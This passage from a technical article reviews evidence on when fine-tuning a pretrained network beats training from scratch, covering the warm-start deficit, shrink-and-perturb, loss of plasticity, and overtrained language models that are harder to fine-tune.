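A bound on the error points the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Improved Fine-Tuning by Better Leveraging Pre-Training Data*, suppose that at any setting of the weights, the gradients of the source and target objectives differ by at most Δ. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model's excess error on the target task is then at most of order Δ². After fine-tuning on n examples, it is at most of order

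log(nΔ²)/n

The quality of the pretrained model now appears only inside a logarithm. If the constants are 1 and a better pretrained model lowers Δ² from 1 to 0.1, the bound with 1,000 target examples falls by a third, from 0.0069 to 0.0046. With a million examples, it falls by a sixth, or about 0.000002.

This bound is only an upper limit, so the error itself could depend strongly on the pretrained model even though the bound depends on it weakly. The COCO results show that the choice of starting point matters at 1,000 examples, where the bound, if read as a prediction, would make it fairly unimportant. The bound is therefore consistent with the advantage shrinking as target data grows, but it doesn't explain why the advantage is so large when there is little data. Liu, Xu and colleagues concluded that the pretrained weights alone carry over too little from pretraining, so they also trained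 on selected pretraining images during fine-tuning. With a network pretrained without labels, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.9% across eight image collections.

### What moves the crossover

The aircraft classifier caught up at 1,600 images, while the detector was still far behind at 3,500. The number of images needed to catch up depends on at least four things.

Larger models need more data to train from scratch, so pretraining still helps them at larger amounts of target data. In the formula for Python, ten times as many weights multiplies the effective data transferred by 10^0.38, or 2.4. With 30 million characters of Python, pretraining effectively multiplies the target data by about 26 for a model with 400 million weights and by 11 for one with 40 million. A model ten times larger can have 2.9 times as much target data and get the same multiplier. In object detection, however,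 size made no visible difference. A detector with about four times the computation of a ResNet-101, which Kaiming He and colleagues trained on all of COCO, scored 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining.

Similarity between source and target matters at least as much. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining text raised the multiplier for Python almost fourfold at 300,000 characters. In images, the benefit seems to depend on whether pretraining taught the distinctions that the target task needs. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than Stanford Cars does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into only 10 classes, while Stanford Cars has 196, defined by make, model and year. That is probably why pretraining added so little on Stanford Cars. It helped more on a collection of cat and dog photographs, where most of the breeds are already ImageNet classes.

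Pretraining also helps less when its labels lack information the target task needs. ImageNet labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is. In object detection, when He and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one closely, the model trained from scratch scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than the pretrained one. In locating the joints of people's bodies, which demands even more precision, the model trained from scratch caught up without any extra training. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) likewise reports large differences between language data sets in how much pretraining carries over. It recommends spending on pretraining where the transfer gap is small and on target data where it is large. The study did not vary model size.

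Label noise can prolong the advantage, but only if fine-tuning keeps pulling the weights towards their starting point. In the linear example with 1,000 weights, if there is no penalty on distance from the start, the starting point stops affecting the fit once there are more examples than weights, with or without noise. With the best such penalty and a noise variance of 0.1, Dar and colleagues' formula gives an excess error at 2,000 examples of 0.084 when starting from zero and 0.056 when starting from the good start. At 10,000 examples the errors are 0.0110 and 0.0105. Noisy labels mean that more data is needed to determine the weights, so prior knowledge stays useful for longer and the advantage fades gradually, with no definite end.

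Augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, stands in for extra data, so He and colleagues expected it to weaken the case for pretraining. When they randomly rescaled the COCO images, the pretrained and random starts still performed comparably, but both needed longer training schedules, and the random start needed the longest. Since the two were already level without this augmentation, the experiment couldn't show whether augmentation lets the random start catch up with less data.

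### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work with large models has found that training from scratch eventually becomes better than starting from a pretrained model, but only with more data than most projects have. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on web text, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. In 130 of these, they continued training a multilingual model on a single language. This was more efficient than training from scratch up to a threshold of between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, above which training from scratch was better.

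Many languages don't have that much text. The Hindi and Swahili runs were already repeating their data, with diminishing returns. The Portuguese experiment described earlier used 120 billion tokens, just below the range, and the pretrained model still scored more than twice as high as the one trained from random weights, a surprisingly large difference so near a crossover. But that experiment compared benchmark scores, while Longpre and colleagues measured loss, and its model had been pretrained mainly on English.

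For scientific data the results are mixed, and most studies stop before any crossover. *A Foundation Model for Material Fracture Prediction* (Marcato, Pachalieva and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer to predict how cracks spread through a material. Accurate physical simulations take a lot of computation, so the team pretrained the model on an unlimited supply of crude rule-based ones. With 5,000 accurate simulations, the model trained from scratch overfitted, and pretraining improved the validation result by 72%. With 50,000, the two approaches were comparable, although the pretrained models still converged faster and reached a lower final loss.

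The pretraining data in that study were synthetic, easy to generate and only roughly accurate, so the early advantage came from general patterns of crack growth that the network could otherwise have learned from more accurate simulations. Similarly, the wavelets built into the network in the texture study helped most when target data were scarce.

*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) studies networks that predict the forces between atoms. For salt water, fine-tuned models reproduced the arrangement of water around the ions broadly correctly with 10% of the training data, while the model trained from scratch came close to a reasonable arrangement only with all of it. On SPICE, another benchmark in the study, plain fine-tuning won at every fraction of the data tested.

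A potential for screening new materials has to be accurate on the target data and also behave sensibly on structures unlike those in the fine-tuning set. The pretrained model was trained on a far wider range of structures, and fine-tuning preserves some of this breadth. A network trained from scratch could therefore match a fine-tuned one on the target test set and still be the worse choice. Continuing to train on other materials alongside the target preserves more of the breadth, but takes about 3 to 15 times as much compute as plain fine-tuning.

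The most extreme recent result needs more caution. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) examines models that learn to annotate scientific data by imitating recorded demonstrations. On a shape-matching task that differed from the pretraining tasks, a pretrained model reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 training steps and 77.7% after 5,000, while a model trained from scratch scored 0% at both points. The paper concludes that longer training can't make up for missing pretraining, but 5,000 steps is a short run. In the image experiments, training from scratch eventually worked, but it needed about 19,500 steps on average to get near its best. A score of exactly zero also suggests that the network had not begun to learn the task, so the result is weak evidence of where a crossover would lie.

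Besides fine-tuning and training from scratch, a third option is to mix a modest amount of target data into pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares doing this from the beginning of pretraining and then fine-tuning with keeping the data only for fine-tuning. On music-related text, after 40 billion tokens of pretraining, mixing lowered the loss by at least 0.5% for target sets of 3, 30 and 300 million tokens. After 120 billion tokens or more, the gain stayed high for the largest set, but the small sets did worse because the model saw the same text too many times. For sets of tens of millions of tokens or fewer, adding the target data only in the last 20 billion tokens of a 200-billion-token run may beat keeping it for fine-tuning.

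## When a pretrained start generalises worse than a fresh one

Small models pretrained on text ended up worse at Python than fresh ones when there was plenty of Python to train on. More surprisingly, a previously trained network can also do worse than a fresh one when both rounds of training use the same kind of data. Suppose a company trained an image classifier in March on the pictures its users had uploaded so far, and has twice as many pictures by June. It can continue training the March network on all the pictures, which is called a warm start, or train the same architecture on all of them from random weights. The warm start can generalise worse, even though the March network already handles half of the pictures and should need less training.

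### The warm-start deficit

Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm starts do save time but usually generalise worse. They split the training images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at random into two halves. They trained a network to convergence on the first half and then continued on all the images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on all the images from random weights. A ResNet-18 with the Adam optimiser reached these accuracies on held-out images, in per cent:

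| Data set | After the first half | Warm start, all data | Fresh start, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

The warm-start deficit is the accuracy a warm-started network loses relative to a fresh one. It was 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100. Both networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, so the whole deficit there is a difference between their generalisation gaps. Doubling the data raised accuracy by 7.5 points for the fresh network but only 3.9 for the warm-started one. A three-layer network without convolutions gained almost nothing from continued training, going from 36.0% after the first half of CIFAR-10 to 36.1% after continuing on the full dataset, while a fresh one reached 39.4%.

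On SVHN, the easiest of the three tasks, the deficit was almost zero with Adam but 1.9 points with plain stochastic gradient descent. These experiments used a constant learning rate and no augmentation, so the networks could overfit more easily than they would in practice. Later experiments with both augmentation and a learning-rate schedule found smaller deficits.

Ash and Adams saved the network every five epochs during the first round of training, on half the data, and found that even a few epochs lowered the final accuracy. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* reports a deficit after 5 to 10 epochs with the Adam optimiser, before the network has fitted the first half perfectly, so stopping the first round early would not prevent it. The deficit appeared with all four optimisers the study tested, and in wider and deeper networks. Phasing in the second half gradually did not remove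 it, and dividing the data into more stages or giving each stage a different mix of classes made it larger.

When Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images and trained to convergence after each batch, the deficit grew as the data accumulated. They found the same pattern in a network that classified film reviews.

They also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started ResNets matched the fresh ones, but took about as long to train, and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights. A warm start therefore did well only if the second round of training undid most of the first. In ordinary fine-tuning, networks that stayed closer to their pretrained weights tended to have smaller gaps between training and test error, but here the networks that stayed closest to their starting point did worst.

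### Why linear regression has no deficit

In linear regression, a warm start and a fresh start from the same random weights end at the same solution. Gradient descent moves the weights only within the span of the training inputs, so it ends at the fit nearest its starting point. Every image in the first half is also in the full set, so training on the first half moves the weights only in directions that training on the full set can correct. Both runs leave the part of the weights outside the full set's span at its random starting value.

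For example, suppose a linear model has three weights and two training examples, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and a target of 2 for each. Starting from zero, gradient descent on the first example alone ends at weights (1, 1, 0). Continuing on both examples leads to (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), the same weights as training on both from zero.

The logistic regression models that Ash and Adams trained behaved almost this way. Their loss is convex, and a warm start never lowered their test accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points.

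The deficit must therefore come from something these models lack, and the obvious candidate is features that change during training. In a diagonal linear network, irrelevant features inherited from pretraining can survive fine-tuning. Half of a data set contains more accidental patterns than the whole, so the first round of training may strengthen features that training on all the data would have left weak. Ash and Adams similarly suggest that the first round may rule out the solutions that would explain the data most naturally. Neither idea explains which features cause the deficit in a real image network.

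### Unbalanced gradients, and shrink-and-perturb

At the start of the second round, the network already classifies the old images confidently, so their loss is almost zero and so are their gradients. The new images have much larger gradients and dominate the first updates. Ash and Adams measured this imbalance and proposed a correction called shrink-and-perturb, which they apply each time new data arrive:

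1. Multiply every weight by a constant λ between 0 and 1.
2. Add a little random noise, in practice the weights of a freshly initialised network multiplied by a small number.
3. Train on all the data as usual.

In a network of rectified linear units with L layers, no bias terms and no batch normalisation, shrinking the weights by a factor of λ multiplies the outputs by λ^L just before they are converted to probabilities. The network makes the same predictions with less confidence. With three layers, λ = 0.6, and an image whose correct class leads its only rival by 10, shrinking reduces the lead to 2.16 and the probability of the correct class from 0.99995 to 0.90. The image's gradient at the output is proportional to one minus that probability, so it becomes about 2,300 times larger. The old images therefore influence training again, even though the network still classifies them as it did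 before.

When CIFAR-10 arrived 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch after each batch and took much less time. Smaller values of λ sometimes beat retraining. Other ways of disturbing the weights worked less well. Adding noise without shrinking raised a warm-started ResNet's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.4%, close to the fresh network's 55.2%, but training took 165 minutes, compared with 34 for the fresh one. Shrinking only the last layer did not help. Strong weight decay raised the accuracy of both networks but left a large gap between them, with the fresh one at 72.7% and the warm-started one at 63.9%.

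The remedy is better supported than the explanation for it. In *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) compared the gradients of old and new images class by class and found that the difference disappeared after about 100 updates. Filling each batch with equal numbers of old and new images did not change accuracy. A brief imbalance could still matter if the first updates determine which basin the network ends up in, but nobody has shown that they do here.

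### Networks that fit new data but don't learn new features

Loss of plasticity is a trained network's reduced ability to learn from new data. The network may no longer reduce its training loss on new examples, or it may fit them but generalise poorly. The warm-start deficit is the second kind, which matters when choosing a remedy.

In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained four architectures on between 10% and 100% of an image data set, in some runs with up to half the labels replaced by random ones, and then on the complete set with correct labels. Smaller subsets got proportionally more epochs, so every network made the same number of updates in the first round. Smaller subsets and noisier labels each lowered the final test accuracy, and combining them lowered it most. The warm-started networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, so their lower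 test accuracy did not come from a failure to fit the training data.

They then took the hardest case, 10% of the data with half the labels random, and tried remedies from the literature. Four methods designed to keep networks able to reduce their training loss sped up fitting, but none improved test accuracy. Weight decay and augmentation each closed part of the deficit. The best single method on every data set was a version of shrink-and-perturb that replaced the weights with a mixture of 80% initial values and 20% trained ones. They also checked three supposed warning signs: large weights, inactive units and features that occupy few dimensions. None consistently tracked test accuracy.

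One hypothesis is that warm-started networks explore too little. According to *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, noise in the early updates normally moves a network from one region to another until it reaches a basin wide enough to hold it. Some of this noise comes from irrelevant details such as backgrounds. A network that has learned to ignore those details has less noise in its gradients, so it may settle in a narrower basin that generalises worse. Consistent with this, a tenfold higher learning rate in the second round of training substantially reduced the deficit. But many explanations would predict that result, and flatness is an unreliable guide to generalisation in fine-tuned networks.

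In the same study, the researchers reset parts of the trained ResNet-18 to random values before the second round, to find which layers caused the worse generalisation. Resetting a few layers was not enough. The network generalised as well as a fresh one only when they reset its upper part, and keeping the few remaining lower layers didn't speed up training.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that the second round fits the new data without changing the network's features enough. They relate this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training set early and learns to generalise only much later, when its features change. What matters for this change, they say, is the effective learning rate. In a network with normalisation layers, a step of fixed size matters less as the weights grow. For plain gradient descent,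 the effective rate is

η / ‖θ‖²

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the weights triple in length during the first round, the same η has a ninth of its original effect in the second.

One method scales each layer's weights back to their initial norm after every update, so that they can't grow, and raises the learning rate again when new data arrive. Convolutional networks trained this way for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, and then for 70 epochs on all of it, reached the same final accuracy whichever fraction they started with. Raising the learning rate without limiting the weights closed less of the deficit. The updates were about the same size as with the full method, but they changed the hidden units' activations less.

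Large weights may therefore do harm through their effect on the learning rate, which would explain why their size alone predicted so little for Lee and colleagues. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats weight growth as a main cause of lost plasticity. Its method shrinks each layer's weights slightly towards their initial size after every update and adjusts the bias terms so that the network's predictions stay the same. In the paper's test, networks trained on half the data for 100 epochs and then on all of it for another 100. Penalties on the weights usually made small networks more accurate than a fresh start but brought no advantage for VGG-16, a larger convolutional network. Shrink-and-perturb gave marginal gains in small networks but sometimes beat a fresh start in VGG-16. A remedy tested on one small architecture may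 therefore not work on another.

### Continuing at lower cost than retraining

Resetting weights discards some of what the network has learned, so accuracy drops right after each reset. Lee and colleagues avoid most of this drop by training one copy of the network while keeping a second copy that is a slow moving average of the first. Every ten epochs, they replace the training copy with the average. With augmentation and weight decay, this method beat fresh networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, where the deficit was largest, harder resets worked better.

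Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest reset that restores plasticity. A trained weight matrix W typically stretches its inputs far more in some directions than in others. FIRE replaces W with the closest matrix that stretches by the same amount in every direction it keeps:

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

Networks whose weight matrices stretch inputs evenly in all directions tend to have less sharply curved losses and fewer inactive units. Five steps of a simple iteration approximate FIRE's formula well enough and add less than 1% to training time. After initial training on 10% of the data, FIRE beat every other method tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16. On CIFAR-100 with a small vision transformer, a method that uses the data to decide how much to shrink the weights did better than FIRE.

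Verwimp and colleagues measured how much computation continued training saves. Their networks first learned some of the classes in a data set and then all of them, with standard augmentation and a learning rate that fell gradually. The modified version added shrink-and-perturb, a penalty on distance from the initial random weights, and less frequent sampling of the easiest and hardest old images. The test accuracies were, in per cent:

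| Data (old + new classes) | Fresh start | Plain warm start | Modified warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8 + 2) | 83.3 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (70 + 30) | 65.9 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-100 (80 + 20) | 62.3 | 62.2 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-200 (180 + 20) | 55.2 | 53.5 | 59.6 |
| Product photographs (100 + 23) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |

The plain warm start scored at most 2 points lower than the fresh start, and slightly higher on the product photographs. Ash and Adams found a much larger deficit, but the two set-ups differ in more than augmentation and schedule, because most classes here were available from the beginning.

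Part of the advantage in the last column comes from the regularisers rather than the warm start. On CIFAR-100, a fresh network with the same penalty on distance from its initial weights reached 67.9%. To match that stronger baseline, the modified warm start needed 2.6 times fewer updates when the learning rate fell twice as fast, and 4.3 times fewer when it fell four times as fast. These figures exclude training the old network, which Verwimp and colleagues treat as already done. If data arrive only once, the total computation may not fall. The saving is clearest when data keep arriving, because the alternative is to retrain from scratch every time.

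### Starting from different data

Ash and Adams also tested ordinary transfer learning, where the pretrained start comes from a different data set. They trained a ResNet-18 to convergence on one image data set and continued on varying fractions of another. With little target data, the pretrained start often did better, but as the fraction grew, the fresh start frequently overtook it. For some pairs of dissimilar data sets, the fresh start did better at every amount of target data, which is negative transfer. Ash and Adams say that the crossover is hard to predict because it depends on the model and on the statistics of the data.

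With λ = 0.3 and very little noise, shrink-and-perturb did at least as well as the better of the pretrained and fresh starts at each amount of target data, so there was no need to predict which start would do better.

Even a closely related source can do harm. Achille and colleagues trained networks on blurred images first and sharp ones afterwards, and these networks never did as well as networks trained only on sharp images. The blurred images showed the same kinds of object as the sharp ones and lacked only fine detail.

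These results probably don't contradict the experiments in which ImageNet pretraining beat a fresh start in almost every combination of architecture and data set. A network trained to convergence on a modest data set without augmentation has probably learned narrower features than one trained on ImageNet. The findings would conflict only if a fresh start also overtook pretraining on sources as broad as ImageNet. In object detection on the full COCO data set, networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch reached about the same final accuracy.

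### Overtrained language models

Language-model developers face a related choice, how long to pretrain before fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers published copies of it from different points in pretraining. The pretrained model kept improving up to the last copy, at 3 trillion tokens. But when the researchers fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate separately for each, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on science exam questions than the copy from 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of a copy with half as much pretraining. The researchers did not find the effect in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

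When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned on images with text, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on the image task. But overtraining also made the model forget more of what it already knew, such as everyday physical reasoning.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining. A simple calculation for a two-layer linear network shows how this can outweigh the benefit of more training. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but the feature also gives the noise something new to disturb. With d inputs and noise of scale γ on each weight, the net change in loss after adding the noise is

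(2dγ² − σ)·σ

If d = 100 and γ = 0.05, then 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04, so pretraining should stop before it reaches the weak features. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delays the harm, but the network then learns the new task less well.

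*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* proposes that the falling learning rate in pretraining contributes more to catastrophic overtraining than the number of tokens does. As a stand-in for sharpness, the researchers measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. The developers of SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B held the learning rate constant and lowered it only near the end of pretraining. In both models, the measure stayed flat and then rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

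The learning rate in fine-tuning matters too. The researchers fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights and compared runs that had reached the same training loss on the instruction data. Runs with higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their internal activations had turned further from those of the pretrained model. This is a clear example of implicit regularisation, since runs with the same starting point and the same loss reached different solutions.

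The evidence about pretraining is weaker. The timing in SmolLM3-3B is suggestive, but the researchers say they can't claim it shows causation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small pretraining runs, yet the longer runs were still more sensitive to noise, so the falling rate may be only part of the cause. The learning-rate study also reports only training loss on the instruction data, so it doesn't show whether low rates make the model worse at following new instructions.

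Both studies compare pretrained models that had different amounts of pretraining. Neither tests a randomly initialised model, which could hardly learn English from an instruction data set. Overtraining is therefore a reason to choose the length of pretraining carefully, but it does not show that fine-tuning is worse than training from scratch.

### Why the first round helps in one case and hurts in the other

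Both networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment fit the training set perfectly, so the warm-started network's worse generalisation is an effect of implicit regularisation. The same kind of effect gave the good start its advantage in the small EuroSAT sample. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore compatible with the regularisation account, but it counts against the idea that any earlier training makes a useful prior.

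The experiments that favour pretraining differ from those that favour a fresh start in several ways at once:

| | Pretraining that helped | Warm starts that hurt | What experiments have varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source size | Often many times the target, such as 1.28 million images for 8,144 photographs of cars | 10% to 50% of the target set | A larger source gives a smaller deficit, tested only up to the size of the target |
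| Source variety | Broad, such as 1,000 categories | Part of the target set | Only together with size |
| Source labels | Mostly correct, or none | Correct or partly random | Random labels increase the deficit |
| Target size | Often small | Tens of thousands of images | More target data shrinks the advantage and can reverse it |
| Training recipe | Usually augmentation and a falling learning rate | Often neither | Augmentation shrinks the deficit |

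Training first on half the target data gives a network no information that a fresh network trained on the full set lacks, and any bias this first round adds is as likely to hurt as to help. Pretraining on ImageNet differs because ImageNet contains a great deal that a few thousand photographs of cars do not, and this extra information can outweigh the harm from a biased start.

But extra information can't be the whole explanation, because Erhan and colleagues improved generalisation on MNIST by pretraining on exactly the images in the target set. Their pretraining ignored the labels, so it had to learn about the images themselves, whereas a first round with labels can fit a small set by using whatever happens to separate its classes. The type of training in the first round probably matters as well as the data, although none of the warm-start experiments compared training with and without labels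 on the same images.

Han and colleagues trained a GPT model with 100 million weights on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of that text and web pages. Continuing from the trained weights beat resetting them all, even when the first round had run well past the best validation loss. The gap narrowed as the first round grew longer. A reset language model has a lot to relearn, so this result may partly reflect training time, as many early comparisons with ImageNet pretraining did. Pretraining on a large source can still hurt, however. The small Python models were pretrained on 24 billion characters and did worse than fresh ones when they had enough target data.

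An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the target set and training recipe fixed while varying the size of the source set from half that of the target to a hundred times it. The source would come from the same distribution as the target but share no examples with it. If the deficit comes from accidental patterns in a small first sample, it should fade as the source grows and turn into an advantage. If it comes from large weights and a low effective learning rate, a larger source should not remove it, but scaling down the weights before the second round of training should. Lee and colleagues and Ash and Adams tested only sources no larger than the target.
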